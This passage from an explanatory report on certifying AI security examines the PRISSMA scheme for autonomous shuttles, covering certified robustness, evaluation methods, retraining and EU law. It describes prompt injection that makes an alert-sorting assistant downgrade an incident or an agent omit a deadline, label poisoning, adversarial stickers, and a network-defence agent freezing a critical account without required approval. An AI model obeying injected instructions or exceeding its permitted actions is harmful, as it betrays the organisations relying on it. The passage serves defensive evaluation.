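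Nobody can calculate *p* exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower bound from samples, and the guarantee has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. If every noisy copy gets the same label, it takes 688 copies to establish *p* ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. Certifying every frame from a camera that takes ten frames a second would therefore require almost 7,000 runs of the model per second. Developers can instead certify a set of test images in advance, but the shuttle must still run the model several times per frame to use the smoothed classifier.

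A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A smoothed model can be certified even if it consistently mistakes a stop sign for a billboard. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. Cohen and colleagues' models reached the following values on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

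| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognise, which is why ordinary accuracy also falls. The figures date from 2019 and come from a task with 1,000 classes, so they don't indicate how well a current model would do on a few dozen road signs.

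### Why the radius does not cover a sticker

A certified radius of 1.16 covers a faint pattern that changes each of the 10,000 pixels by 0.01, because the pattern's size is 1.0. The sticker in the same example changes 100 pixels from black to white or the reverse, so its size is √100 = 10, more than eight times the certified radius. The certificate covers the complete reversal of only one pixel.

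Raising the noise does not solve this. To certify a radius of 10 at p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 4.3, more than four times the whole range from black to white, and no sign would be recognisable. A better calculation cannot extend the radius either, because Cohen and colleagues prove that the class probabilities alone cannot guarantee anything beyond it. The sticker also grows in the image as the shuttle approaches. If it covers 10 by 10 pixels at 40 metres, it covers about 40 by 40 at 10 metres, and the size of the perturbation rises from 10 to 40. Sharper images tolerate more noise, which offsets some of this growth but does not close the original gap.

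The L2 norm is a poor description of what a person with a sticker can do, because they can change a small area of the image by any amount but cannot change the rest. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only L2 balls and describes work on regions of other shapes.

A proof suited to stickers could rely on counting votes instead of adding noise. Suppose the model classifies 20 vertical strips of the sign separately, giving 14 votes for "stop" and six for something else. A sticker that touches only three strips can change at most three votes, so "stop" would still win by at least 11 to 9, whatever the attacker prints. But each strip contains little of the sign, so the model will make more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

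Certified robustness was still a specialised tool when last clearly assessed. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) calls randomised smoothing the state-of-the-art certifiable method for the L2 norm, five years after Cohen and colleagues' proof. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks still lists theoretical limits on robustness among the main challenges, and the 2022 overview cites several negative results that point to an inherent conflict between robustness and accuracy. How far the methods have advanced on road images in 2026 is unclear. A scheme could ask developers for their certified accuracy against faint changes and, if they have a suitable method, against stickers of a stated size. It should not accept an L2 radius as evidence that the shuttle withstands altered signs.

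### Should objectives describe behaviour?

Nearly all of PRISSMA's objectives protect resources, such as keys, messages, training data and sensor readings. The sticker on the stop sign damages none of them. The camera accurately records a sign with a sticker on it, the model's parameters are intact, and every signature is valid. The service could meet every objective about resources and the shuttle could still drive past the sign.

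Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) generalise this point in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find out whether a weakness leads to real harm. Success has usually meant gaining access to something, such as an administrator's account. The paper proposes counting an attack on an AI-based system as successful when an attacker can feasibly make the AI's behaviour violate an *operational objective*, an outcome the system must preserve even under attack.

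One example is an AI assistant that sorts security alerts for a company. An attacker plants instructions in a text that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no analyst looks at it. The attacker has not stolen a password or altered a database, but the assistant has failed to do the job the company wanted it to do.

An operational objective can be a hard constraint, such as never carrying out a destructive action without a person's authorisation, or a threshold, such as keeping the accuracy of alert sorting above a set level while somebody feeds the assistant misleading input. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want owners to set these objectives before testing, because the same behaviour may be harmless in one setting and serious in another. They also accept a success rate over many runs as evidence, since a model can respond differently to the same attack.

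Existing methods may already allow objectives about behaviour. PRISSMA's list of assets includes functions such as perception and automated driving, both of which need integrity, and "the integrity of perception" is arguably such an objective. But the phrase does not specify which errors count or how many are tolerable. Allahbakhsh and colleagues mostly add the requirement that somebody specify both in advance. Their paper consists of definitions, a workflow and a worked example, so it does not show that testers who follow it find more weaknesses.

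A more serious difficulty is that behavioural objectives make security hard to separate from safety. A shuttle that misses a stop sign in fog behaves the same way as one that misses it because someone put a sticker on it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues count a failure as a security issue only if an attacker has a feasible path to causing it under a stated threat model. This criterion works in a planned test, where the testers know what they did to the sign, but it helps much less in investigating an accident.

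Responsibility is also harder to assign with a behavioural objective. If a communication unit accepts a replayed message, its maker has to repair it. If the shuttle fails to stop, the cause could be the camera, the model, the map or the brakes, and four suppliers may blame one another. Behavioural objectives therefore suit the whole service, for which PRISSMA has no usable objective, while objectives about resources suit the components.

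The two kinds of objective also catch different attacks. Resource objectives miss the sticker attack, while behavioural tests miss the theft of travel records because the shuttle drives just as well afterwards. Behavioural tests would probably also miss a backdoor, unless the testers happened to use its trigger. Only protecting the training data and the development site has much chance of preventing a backdoor. Allahbakhsh and colleagues likewise keep conventional testing and add tests of behaviour.

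Software agents could benefit most from behavioural objectives, because nobody can list all the texts that might mislead them. For the bookkeeper's agent, the firm could set a hard constraint that no payment goes to a new account number until she has confirmed it. A check like Errico's could enforce this, and a single unconfirmed payment to a new account number would show that the check had failed.

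An injected instruction to leave the email about a contract deadline out of the agent's summary is harder to deal with, because no simple check can detect every important omission. The firm could set a threshold, for example that the summary must mention the deadline in at least 99% of test runs with such an instruction planted. Whether 99% is enough depends on what the firm would lose by missing the deadline. If it would lose the whole contract, the bookkeeper should read that mailbox herself.

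## How evaluators check a system whose AI has no specification

Even with a well-written objective, evaluators need something to compare the perception model with. Bannour and colleagues consider this one of the main challenges of AI security. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Assurance means checking that a product meets its requirements, which together form its specification.
2. A learned component usually has no explicit specification, because its training data define its properties only indirectly.
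3. Evaluators therefore have little to check it against.

The first premise describes an evaluator's daily work. In the review *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation*, Patel (2026), a former Common Criteria evaluator, describes a security target that lists twelve cipher suites (sets of encryption algorithms). The evaluator connects to the device and finds that it accepts only nine, which proves the claim false. Patel sees no equivalent for a classifier, because its behaviour is a learned function rather than a list.

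The second premise matters more because developers struggle to write the missing specification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and the car industry, explains why. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. If developers write "person" instead, they have to define a person, and the dictionary offers "human". Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but developers use machine learning precisely where the gap between the concept and the available data is wide.

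Without a specification, evaluators may not recognise a security vulnerability when they find one. A model that classifies a cat as a person has clearly made a mistake. Bannour and colleagues ask how to judge a model that misses a person who is blurred, half hidden or badly lit, when nobody has stated what it should do in such cases.

The conclusion is too broad, because evaluators can still test clear cases. Nobody needs a definition of a pedestrian to know that the shuttle must stop for an adult standing in front of it at noon. Evaluators can also test the vehicle's behaviour, as in the earlier claim about crossing the stop line. The argument also doesn't apply to the conventional software that the model runs on. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes written specifications for kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a particular chip. A certification body could check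 chips against these specifications, but according to the paper, no such body exists yet for machine-learning systems.

Delseny and colleagues suggest treating the training set as part of the specification, so it must be correct, complete and consistent. Their white paper leaves out cybersecurity, which matters here because the annotator can tamper with the labels. Suppose the annotator has relabelled 4,000 of the 5,000 images of people waiting at shuttle stops as showing no one, and the developers then set aside 1,000 of the 5,000 at random for testing. About 800 of the test images would have the false label, so a model that never detected anyone at a stop would score about 80% and a sound model about 20%. Evaluators therefore need a reference that the annotator cannot alter, such as test images that the laboratory has labelled itself.

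### Evidence on the model and its data

Under PRISSMA, evaluators ask developers for evidence instead of a specification. This evidence covers the model's accountability, explainability, interpretability, understandability and reliability, and the training data's fairness, representativeness, accuracy, completeness and relevance. Bannour and colleagues set no thresholds and expect evaluators to settle most questions by interpretation. Their stated aim is to verify that the developers made no identifiable mistakes by current standards, which is realistic, but two laboratories could disagree.

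Three of the model's properties concern how well people can understand it, and their definitions overlap so much that an evaluator could hardly fail a model on one and pass it on the others. Explanations may help an investigator find out whether fog or a yellow badge made the model miss a pedestrian, but they do not prevent either failure.

The properties of the data are more useful, but they can conflict. Bannour and colleagues want different groups represented proportionally and classes balanced so that the model does not favour the largest. Suppose the model has separate classes for people on foot and people in wheelchairs, and one person in a hundred along a shuttle's route uses a wheelchair. A set of 10,000 people would need 100 wheelchair users to be proportional and 5,000 to be balanced. The shuttle must stop for everyone, so 5,000, or at least a number well above 100, is the safer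 guide.

It is also hard to prove that a sample is representative. According to Delseny and colleagues, nobody can prove this when the population's distribution is unknown, as it usually is for street scenes. For images, they think it is possible to detect some unrepresentative samples but not to guarantee a representative one.

A security evaluator could object that fairness does not belong in this list. If the model detects children less reliably than adults, the developers have a safety problem and perhaps a discrimination problem, but no attacker is involved. Other frameworks treat fairness and security separately. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, that lists fairness and "safety and security" as two of its six dimensions. Separating them is also practical, because a laboratory that is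 good at breaking into radio units may know little about bias.

Some of the same checks can nevertheless reveal an attack. The annotator's work reduces the number of images labelled as people at stops from 5,000 to 1,000, which a reviewer who compares groups and situations could notice. A group that the model handles badly is also an easier target for an attacker. More generally, data quality matters to security because evaluators who do not know how well the model normally performs cannot tell when somebody has made it worse.

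The objection therefore holds for fairness as a goal, but not for some of the evidence used to assess it. PRISSMA's security framework is part of a larger evaluation that also covers function and safety. That larger evaluation could include the fairness assessment, and the security evaluators could use its figures to look for tampering.

### The operational design domain as an indirect specification

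Bannour and colleagues also require developers to use scenarios to describe the ODD of the system that will contain the model. These scenarios indirectly define what the AI should do in each situation, and evaluators judge all the other evidence against them.

*Tests and Audit Requirements* (Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues), another PRISSMA deliverable, gives the ODD for a trial called Paris2Connect. The ODD includes following other cars, avoiding obstacles, and dealing with intersections and crosswalks, but excludes parking, roundabouts and roadworks. An evaluator can therefore fail a shuttle for not yielding at a crosswalk, but not for being unable to handle a roundabout.

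European type-approval rules take a similar approach, evidently specifying a good deal about a driving system without specifying its model. Régnier and colleagues sort the performance requirements of the EU regulation on automated driving into twelve groups, including normal traffic, critical situations and behaviour at the boundaries of the ODD. They note that none of the requirements refers to an AI component.

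The security target still has to add attackers to each scenario, because an ODD is not meant to describe them. For example, the description of PRISSMA's first shuttle covers rain, darkness and every urban traffic sign, but contains nothing about a sign with stickers on it.

An attacker can also force the shuttle out of its operational design domain (ODD). The Paris2Connect ODD excluded roadworks, so someone with a few traffic cones could have taken the shuttle outside it within a minute. Evaluators should therefore test how the shuttle behaves when it leaves its ODD, and whether an outsider can make it leave repeatedly.

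Some exclusions in the trial existed only because the test track had no roundabout, merging lane or room for a U-turn. A town with a roundabout on its route would need a new ODD and new evidence, even for the same shuttle.

### Specifying what an agent may do

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, apply the idea to software agents that defend company networks. Such an agent might cut off an infected computer or cancel a stolen password without waiting for a person. Its security ODD is a set of permitted combinations:

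ODD_sec ⊆ A × T × D × P

*A* stands for the types of equipment or account affected, *T* for the time window, *D* for the sensitivity of the data and *P* for the defensive action. In the paper's example, the agent is allowed to isolate a non-production computer during normal supervised operation, but not to cancel every credential in the company. If it lacks up-to-date information about planned maintenance, it is only allowed to give advice.

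The same scheme would suit the bookkeeper's agent. Suppose the firm distinguishes two kinds of recipient (known and new), two time windows, two levels of data sensitivity and three actions (summarise, propose a payment, pay). An evaluator can test all 24 combinations, whereas a 100-by-100 greyscale image with 256 levels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to test. The security ODD works because it specifies only the agent's actions, not the judgement behind them. This also means it will not stop the agent from paying a known supplier twice.

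Kang and colleagues also make human oversight measurable. They define it as the probability that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time, estimated from logs and drills. A deployment must pass seven checks, including independent testing, tamper-evident logs and rehearsed ways of undoing an action.

Exceptions are a weak point. The framework can temporarily allow an otherwise forbidden action, for instance when there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the system is intact. An attacker who can imitate ransomware could try to trigger this exception to make the agent shut down a production server. The signals that widen the domain therefore need at least as much protection as the domain itself.

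The paper has two worked scenarios and no measurements from a deployed system. In one scenario, an agent mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware and disrupts a customer service. The agent fails on the ODD and passes on evidence, human intervention and recovery. But it also freezes a software account on a critical server. The scenario puts the agent in the class for reversible actions, while the paper elsewhere classes this action as high-impact. Under that stricter class, two people should have approved it first. Auditors would need firmer definitions for their verdicts to be comparable.

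### Common Criteria, CSPN and site audits

Evaluators also need a method and a budget, whatever they use as a specification. PRISSMA considered two methods for products and one for sites. The CSPN (*Certification de Sécurité de Premier Niveau*, first-level security certification) is a quicker French alternative to the Common Criteria.

| | Common Criteria | CSPN | ISO 27001 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
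| Subject | One version of a product | One version of a product | An organisation's security management |
| Depth | The most thorough, from design to delivery | Resistance to a skilled attacker with little time and few resources | Broad, with little technical testing |
| Time | Months, sometimes years | 25 days of expert testing | Document review and site visits, then yearly audits |
| Cost | Often hundreds of thousands of dollars | Lower | Depends on the site |
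| Validity | Five years | Five years | Three years |
| Recognition | More than 30 countries | France | International standard |

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory traces each requirement through the design and the documentation to the product the customer receives. It examines how the developer manages the product's life cycle, repeats functional tests and looks for vulnerabilities.

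CSPN evaluators spend less time on paperwork. They check that the product matches its security target, search public sources for known weaknesses and try to bypass each security function. ANSSI reviews their report and can ask for more tests. The certificate means that experts attacked the product for 25 days and found no vulnerability.

An ISO 27001 auditor first agrees with the organisation which sites and requirements to cover. The organisation supplies documents, and the auditor visits to check whether practice matches them, then reports any gaps the organisation must close. At the shuttle's training site, the auditor could compare the list of people allowed to edit images with the accounts that can actually do so. The auditor would not normally try to steal one of those accounts.

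A more expensive evaluation can still miss an important flaw. Patel cites a certified PIN-entry device that researchers defeated by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto an internal line. ROCA, a critical flaw in how some chips generated encryption keys, affected products certified at high levels.

Patel also finds that buyers expect too much of the term "vulnerability analysis". In evaluations against American protection profiles, it means searching public sources for known flaws and testing whether they apply, assuming an attacker with basic means. The review sorts failures into nine classes and traces seven to decisions the vendor could have made differently. The other two, limited vulnerability analysis and changes after certification, come from the evaluation method, so vendors cannot fix them. These two matter most for a learned model, because its flaws are hard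 to list and its versions change often. Patel's first-hand experience is from one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and the review gives no failure rates.

### PRISSMA's mixture, task by task

Bannour and colleagues judged full Common Criteria evaluations too expensive for autonomous transport at its present stage. Each critical component would involve a long wait, and suppliers would have to produce a large amount of formal documentation. The researchers also thought CSPN might be too weak for systems in which a security breach can injure or kill passengers. Their compromise starts from CSPN and adds the Common Criteria tasks they considered most efficient.

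| Task | Main source | What evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Security target | CSPN | Check that it clearly identifies the product, environment, assets, threats and security functions |
| Architecture | Common Criteria | Review the argument that attackers cannot bypass or tamper with the security functions |
| Functional specification | Common Criteria | Check that the product's parts and interfaces implement the requirements |
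| Guides | Common Criteria | Install the product from its instructions and check that users can run it securely |
| Functional tests | Common Criteria | Review the tests and how much of the product they cover |
| Vulnerability analysis | CSPN, with repeated rounds | Look for weaknesses and try to exploit them |
| Cryptography | CSPN, with repeated rounds | Check algorithms and keys against ANSSI's rules, and outputs against a reference |

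For a roadside unit, the architecture review can expose a start-up sequence that loads software before checking its signature. The guides matter because many security products ship with protective functions switched off, and an installer who follows poor instructions may never switch them on. To save money, Bannour and colleagues would let any independent body check the guides, and they suggest the car manufacturer. They describe the other tasks but only list the functional tests.

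The additions increase the documentation that evaluators read more than the effort they spend on attacks. For vulnerability analysis, PRISSMA reuses the CSPN's resource limits. Bannour and colleagues want the result to correspond to a "high" assurance level, but they acknowledge that 10 days of vulnerability work does not give the same result as 40. If evaluators get no more time than in a CSPN, the mixture only partly answers the objection that the CSPN is too weak for systems that can kill people.

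The tasks also suit a radio unit much better than a perception model. To check encryption, evaluators enter a known key and text and compare the output with that of a reference implementation, and a single wrong bit is a failure. No such reference exists for recognising pedestrians. The functional specification task requires the purpose and behaviour of each module, but the layers of a neural network have no separately stated purposes. Evaluators must therefore rely largely on the separate AI vulnerability analysis, for which PRISSMA requires only the minimal assessment described earlier.

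### Should evaluators attack the model?

ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), scheduled for 1 October 2026 at the International Common Criteria Conference in Rome, describes a modular protection profile for systems based on any kind of machine learning. According to the programme entry, current work concentrates on exploiting the model. The presenters argue that evaluators can instead apply vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing to AI-specific assets, and skip most attacks on the model itself. The underlying standard, BSI's *ISO/IEC 15408-3:2026* (2026), already includes criteria for evaluating modules of this kind.

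An important advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require a specification of the AI. If a tester can change a label in the image store without permission, the developers have failed, however a pedestrian should be defined. Laboratories already have the skills for such tests, and two laboratories should reach similar verdicts. Known incidents also support this approach, since attackers have so far targeted software packages and accounts more often than they have used adversarial patterns.

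Others argue that evaluators must attack the model because the public can. An attacker can put stickers on a stop sign without breaking into anything, so a conventional penetration test would miss this attack. Testers who start outside the company would also miss attacks by an annotator, who already has permission to edit the images. Evaluators can easily close that gap by giving the testers an annotator's account, but to cover the sticker attack, somebody has to test altered signs.

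The presenters take their list of AI assets from prEN 18282, a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, the standard addresses attacks including adversarial examples, poisoned data and poisoned pre-trained components. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a page on the draft by the German standards institute DIN, says the draft covers cybersecurity specific to AI and "not conventional cybersecurity". A profile that used only conventional tests would therefore have to show separately how it dealt with evasion.

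A scheme for the shuttle needs both kinds of test, applied to different threats. Penetration testers should try to reach the image store, the model file and the update server. Specialists should attack the model through the shuttle's cameras and other sensors, where the public can influence its input. The scheme's owner should set a separate budget for testing the model. If one specialist spent the 20 days suggested earlier searching for a better sticker, a shared 25-day budget would leave five days for everything else.

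### Who runs the scheme and how long results last

France already has a chain of responsibility for certifying IT products. A sponsor, usually the developer, requests and pays for the evaluation and chooses the laboratory. ANSSI checks the security target and reviews the laboratory's report, and the prime minister issues the certificate. Laboratories must renew their licence every two years.

PRISSMA keeps most of these roles but leaves the top one, the *scheme owner*, unfilled. The owner would qualify evaluators, maintain the requirements and resolve disagreements. Bannour and colleagues name ANSSI, the vehicle-testing company UTAC and the national type-approval centre as candidates. They urged the partners to choose an owner before the project ended, so that somebody would maintain the framework. Without an owner, nobody could update the list of threats or withdraw a certificate.

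The schemes require independent evaluators because a company that assesses itself may overlook its own mistakes or be tempted to soften the results. But an evaluator who is independent of the developer's staff may still depend on its money. Patel cites earlier research that treats the vendor's choice of a paid laboratory as a structural conflict of interest. This conflict matters most in vulnerability analysis, where the evaluator decides how thoroughly to search. The scheme owner could reduce it by assigning laboratories itself and charging sponsors a fixed fee.

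Component certificates would last five years, during which the developer would send the certifier a monthly report on newly discovered vulnerabilities. If an unchanged product passed another vulnerability analysis at the end, its certificate would run for two more years. If it failed, the operator could get two months to replace it. These rules are stricter than ordinary French practice, which lets the developer choose the form of surveillance.

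Certificates for sites and for the complete service would last three years, with an audit every year. A developers' site that failed an audit and did not correct the problem would lose its certificate and could no longer supply updates. This rule protects the fleet from a compromised site, but if the last update before the audit contained a poisoned model, the shuttles would keep running it because the developers could not send a replacement. The scheme needs an emergency procedure, such as letting the operator return to an older certified model or stop the service.

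Surveillance reports cover the product but not how people configure it. Operators can leave the evaluated configuration through a series of reasonable changes, such as enabling an old encryption method for one customer. Patel recommends a command that reports whether a device is still in its certified configuration. The shuttle's control centre could run such a check on every roadside unit each night.

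### What a certificate is worth after retraining

Bannour and colleagues state that a certificate no longer applies once a single byte of code has changed. Read literally, this rule would let a retrained model keep its certificate, because retraining changes the weights and may leave the code unchanged. Patel counts new weights as a new version, which is the sensible reading because the literal one would defeat the rule's purpose.

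Under that reading, full re-evaluation cannot keep up with retraining. If the developers retrain every month and a Common Criteria evaluation takes nine months, the certified model is nine versions old when the certificate is issued. Even the CSPN's 25 days of testing exceed the roughly 21 working days in a month. PRISSMA's two-year extension does not help, because it applies only to products that have not changed.

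Operators would then have to choose between a certified model and a better one. Patel describes the same dilemma with security patches, where some operators install the patch and no longer run the certified version, while others keep the certificate and a known vulnerability. A town should not have to run a shuttle that fails to detect cyclists at dusk because the improved model is still in the laboratory.

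A cheaper option is *change-impact analysis*. Under PRISSMA's proposal, the developer would present the changes, then decide with the evaluator and the scheme owner which tasks to repeat. Bannour and colleagues admit that they cannot yet define exactly how this would work. ENISA also records an amendment of 8 December 2025 to the EU's Common Criteria scheme that covers the continuity of certificates and the certification of product series.

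For ordinary software, evaluators can compare two versions line by line and repeat the tests for the parts that differ. Retraining a model may change every parameter slightly, so evaluators learn almost nothing from comparing the files. They have to compare behaviour instead, and totals can be misleading. Suppose the old model misses 100 of 10,000 test pedestrians and the new one misses 90. The new model may have corrected 70 old errors and introduced 60 new ones. If most of those 60 were people waiting at stops, the annotator would have succeeded even though the overall score improved. Evaluators should therefore examine every case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

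Like any regression test, this comparison can miss a backdoor. It also provides little evidence about new evasion attacks, since stickers that failed against the old model may work against the new one.

The third option is to certify the process that produces the updates. Patel lists this among the open problems for software that changes continuously. Evaluators would examine how developers collect, check and sign each version, and then inspect a sample of the updates. If they picked three of twelve monthly updates at random, a single poisoned update would have a 25% chance of being among them. Sampling can keep developers careful, but it is too weak to be the main defence.

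Patel also suggests certifying a small, stable core and letting the rest change. For the shuttle, the core could include the stored map of stop signs, the speed limit and an emergency brake that does not depend on the learned model. Because these parts would rarely change, evaluators could examine them thoroughly. The core would limit the damage from a bad update, although a brake triggered by simple distance sensors might miss some dangers that a good perception model would detect.

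Patel notes that no scheme has a workable version of either idea. A combination looks most promising for the shuttle. The core would get a full evaluation, auditors would certify the update process, and every new model would have to pass a fixed set of tests held by the laboratory. Specialists would attack the model once a year and whenever the developers changed its design, sensors or ODD. The certificate would cover the core and the update process, and the town would have to understand that nobody had fully evaluated the latest model.

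### Why secure parts can make an insecure whole

Each component's certificate holds only under conditions that its evaluators accept without testing. The whole service is secure only if somebody meets all these conditions.

The certificates in the following example are invented, but the attacks have all appeared earlier.

| Certified part | What evaluators confirmed | Condition they accepted | Who meets the condition? |
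|---|---|---|---|
| Communication unit | It rejects messages more than two seconds old | The clock is right | Nobody, if the satellite receiver's evaluation covered only position |
| Vehicle computer | It installs only signed models | The developers sign only sound models | The training site, as far as its audit covered the data |
| Training site | Only authorised staff can change images | Recordings from the fleet show normal traffic | Nobody, because anyone on the route can stage a scene |

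In the first row, the communication unit and the satellite receiver both deserve their certificates, yet the combined clock and replay attack still works.

The other two rows depend on each other. The vehicle accepts the model because it comes from a certified site, and the site accepts the recordings because they come from certified vehicles. An attacker who stages scenes along the route can corrupt the model without breaking either component. More certificates would not help, because somebody has to check the recordings independently.

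Parts can also share a weakness. Suppose the shuttle has two perception models, each missing one pedestrian in a hundred. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same person only once in 10,000 cases. But both could miss nearly everyone waiting at a stop if the developers trained them on the annotator's images. Delseny and colleagues recommend using different training sets to protect against corrupted data, but warn that independence between learned components is hard to demonstrate.

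Standard test methods do little to find such combinations. Patel observes that the prescribed tests check one requirement at a time, so nobody has to examine how two functions interact, even within a single product. The Common Criteria provide for composition, and iTeh Standards lists "composed assurance package" among the keywords for the 2026 edition. These packages may help with a radio unit built from a certified chip and certified software, but a shuttle service also includes staff, contracts and control rooms.

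To confirm the combination is secure, the auditors in PRISSMA's final audit would first have to collect the conditions from all the certificates and find out who meets each one, as in the table. They would then compare the certified versions and settings with those in service, and look for suppliers, data and accounts that several components share.

Some questions would still need a test on a real vehicle. Testers could shift a shuttle's clock by ten minutes on a closed track, replay a warning and see what the shuttle does. ISO 27001 auditors do not normally do this kind of work, so the final audit also needs a laboratory. PRISSMA plans to introduce the scheme in three phases. In the first, evaluators would run the whole framework on an experimental service, and Bannour and colleagues expect the first evaluations to fail. The vehicle tests belong in this phase, because in the second one shuttles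 may already serve the public, at low speed and on restricted routes.

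## One scheme for all AI systems or one for each sector

PRISSMA's partners wrote their scheme for road transport, but much of what it requires of the training site would also suit AI used in hospitals. An annotator can mislabel X-rays just as they can mislabel pictures of people at shuttle stops, and the same checks would help in both cases. A sticker on a stop sign, however, is a problem only for vehicles. Whether AI needs one cybersecurity scheme or one for each sector depends partly on how many threats are shared across sectors and how many are specific to one.

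Designers of cybersecurity schemes for AI take three positions. Some want a *horizontal* scheme, with the same rules for AI in every sector. Others would extend the existing IT security schemes to AI. A third group would leave the task to each sector's authorities, who would treat AI as one component among many. EU law contains elements of all three, and in 2026 legislators changed how much it relies on each.

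### The same rules for every sector

The EU AI Act is the main instrument that applies across sectors. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

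The list resembles PRISSMA's four classes of attack, but adds the poisoned pre-trained model that PRISSMA's definition left out. It also helps cover the annotator, who is authorised to edit images and may not count as a third party, because its clause on training data refers to attacks by anyone.

Supporters of a single scheme argue mainly that AI brings the same new weaknesses wherever people use it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, restates this reasoning in amending the AI Act. It lists unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack among the risks specific to AI, and presents the Act as a complement to product laws. Common rules would also give some protection in sectors whose regulators employ no AI specialists, and a company that sells one model to several industries could prepare its evidence once.

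Critics can reply that rules covering all sectors have to be vague. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity without defining it, and a program that sorts job applications can tolerate errors that a shuttle cannot. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article requires no such figure for resistance to attack. A town could therefore read how often a shuttle's perception model recognises stop signs, but not how often it recognises signs that an attacker has put stickers on.

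Supporters answer that technical standards will supply the detail, which is the purpose of the draft European standard prEN 18282. DIN describes it as aimed mainly at organisations in any sector that sell high-risk AI systems or put them into service. According to CEN's catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18282*, it provides objective criteria for deciding whether a solution achieves a given goal related to a vulnerability. This answers only part of the criticism, because somebody still has to set the goal. A general standard could hardly specify how often a shuttle may run a stop sign, though it could specify how to search for a more effective sticker.

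The standard is also late. CEN's entry, as of June 2026, shows that the formal enquiry began on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. DIN (2026) collected German comments until 15 July. CEN plans to publish the standard on 12 January 2027, so developers will probably have only a draft at the end of 2026. Because the draft is not yet a harmonised standard, following it gives no legal presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

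The omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in certain regulated products. In some of those product sectors, manufacturers may avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards or official common specifications that cover all the high-risk requirements. The progress of prEN 18282 therefore affects who assesses a product, as well as the criteria they use.

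Two other horizontal instruments are less demanding. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), which a national standards body published in January, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 16 pages. It does not cover systems that academics build only for research and never deploy. In the United States, NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Both can help a developer find missing safeguards, but neither replaces an evaluation.

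Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply to every AI system. The bookkeeper's agent is neither a safety component nor on the list of sensitive uses, so its developer does not have to comply with it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also examines Article 55, which sets separate duties for certain general-purpose models. If the agent uses such a model, the provider must protect the model, but that does not limit what the agent can do with the firm's bank account.

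### Extending the schemes that already exist

In *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI*, the ENISA report mentioned earlier, Polemi and Praça (2023) recommend treating AI security as an addition to an organisation's existing IT security. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary infrastructure and share its weaknesses. For example, an attacker who steals an administrator's password can replace a model without knowing anything about machine learning. They also list certification among the general foundations of cybersecurity rather than the practices specific to AI.

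An AI protection profile would apply this approach to the Common Criteria. Laboratories could use such a profile within the EUCC, the EU's version of Common Criteria certification, which has applied since February 2025. The EUCC offers "substantial" and "high" assurance levels, and PRISSMA wanted "high" for its critical components. A roadside unit could go through this scheme now. A perception model could too, but missing specifications and frequent retraining would still be problems.

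The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected hardware and software, is better suited to products that change. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, including those in its operational environment, and handle its vulnerabilities for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. They must also exercise due diligence over third-party components. These would include a purchased pre-trained model, although the Act does not specify what diligence means when the buyer cannot inspect the training images.

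Reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a correction becomes available. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027. The supporting standards are also unfinished. CEN's *prEN 40000-1-1*, which covers their vocabulary, was still at enquiry in a copy from June 2026, with publication planned for 6 December.

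This approach may lead people to force AI threats into categories designed for other software. Koutidis and colleagues did something like this when they prepared their security monitoring product for the Cyber Resilience Act. They linked unsafe autonomous actions and prompt manipulation to a requirement that they summarise as minimising negative impact. In the Act, that requirement concerns the availability of services provided by other devices or networks. An injected instruction could make the product ignore a serious alert without making any service unavailable, so the requirement fits poorly.

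The same case also supports extension, because the team did not need a separate scheme. It added AI controls to its existing process and also linked the AI threats to the manufacturer's general duties, which include a broad risk assessment. However, the pilot involved one product and six engineers, and was meant only to prepare for a declaration of conformity. The paper therefore shows that a small company can organise the work this way, but not that an outside evaluator would accept the result.

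### A product under both Acts

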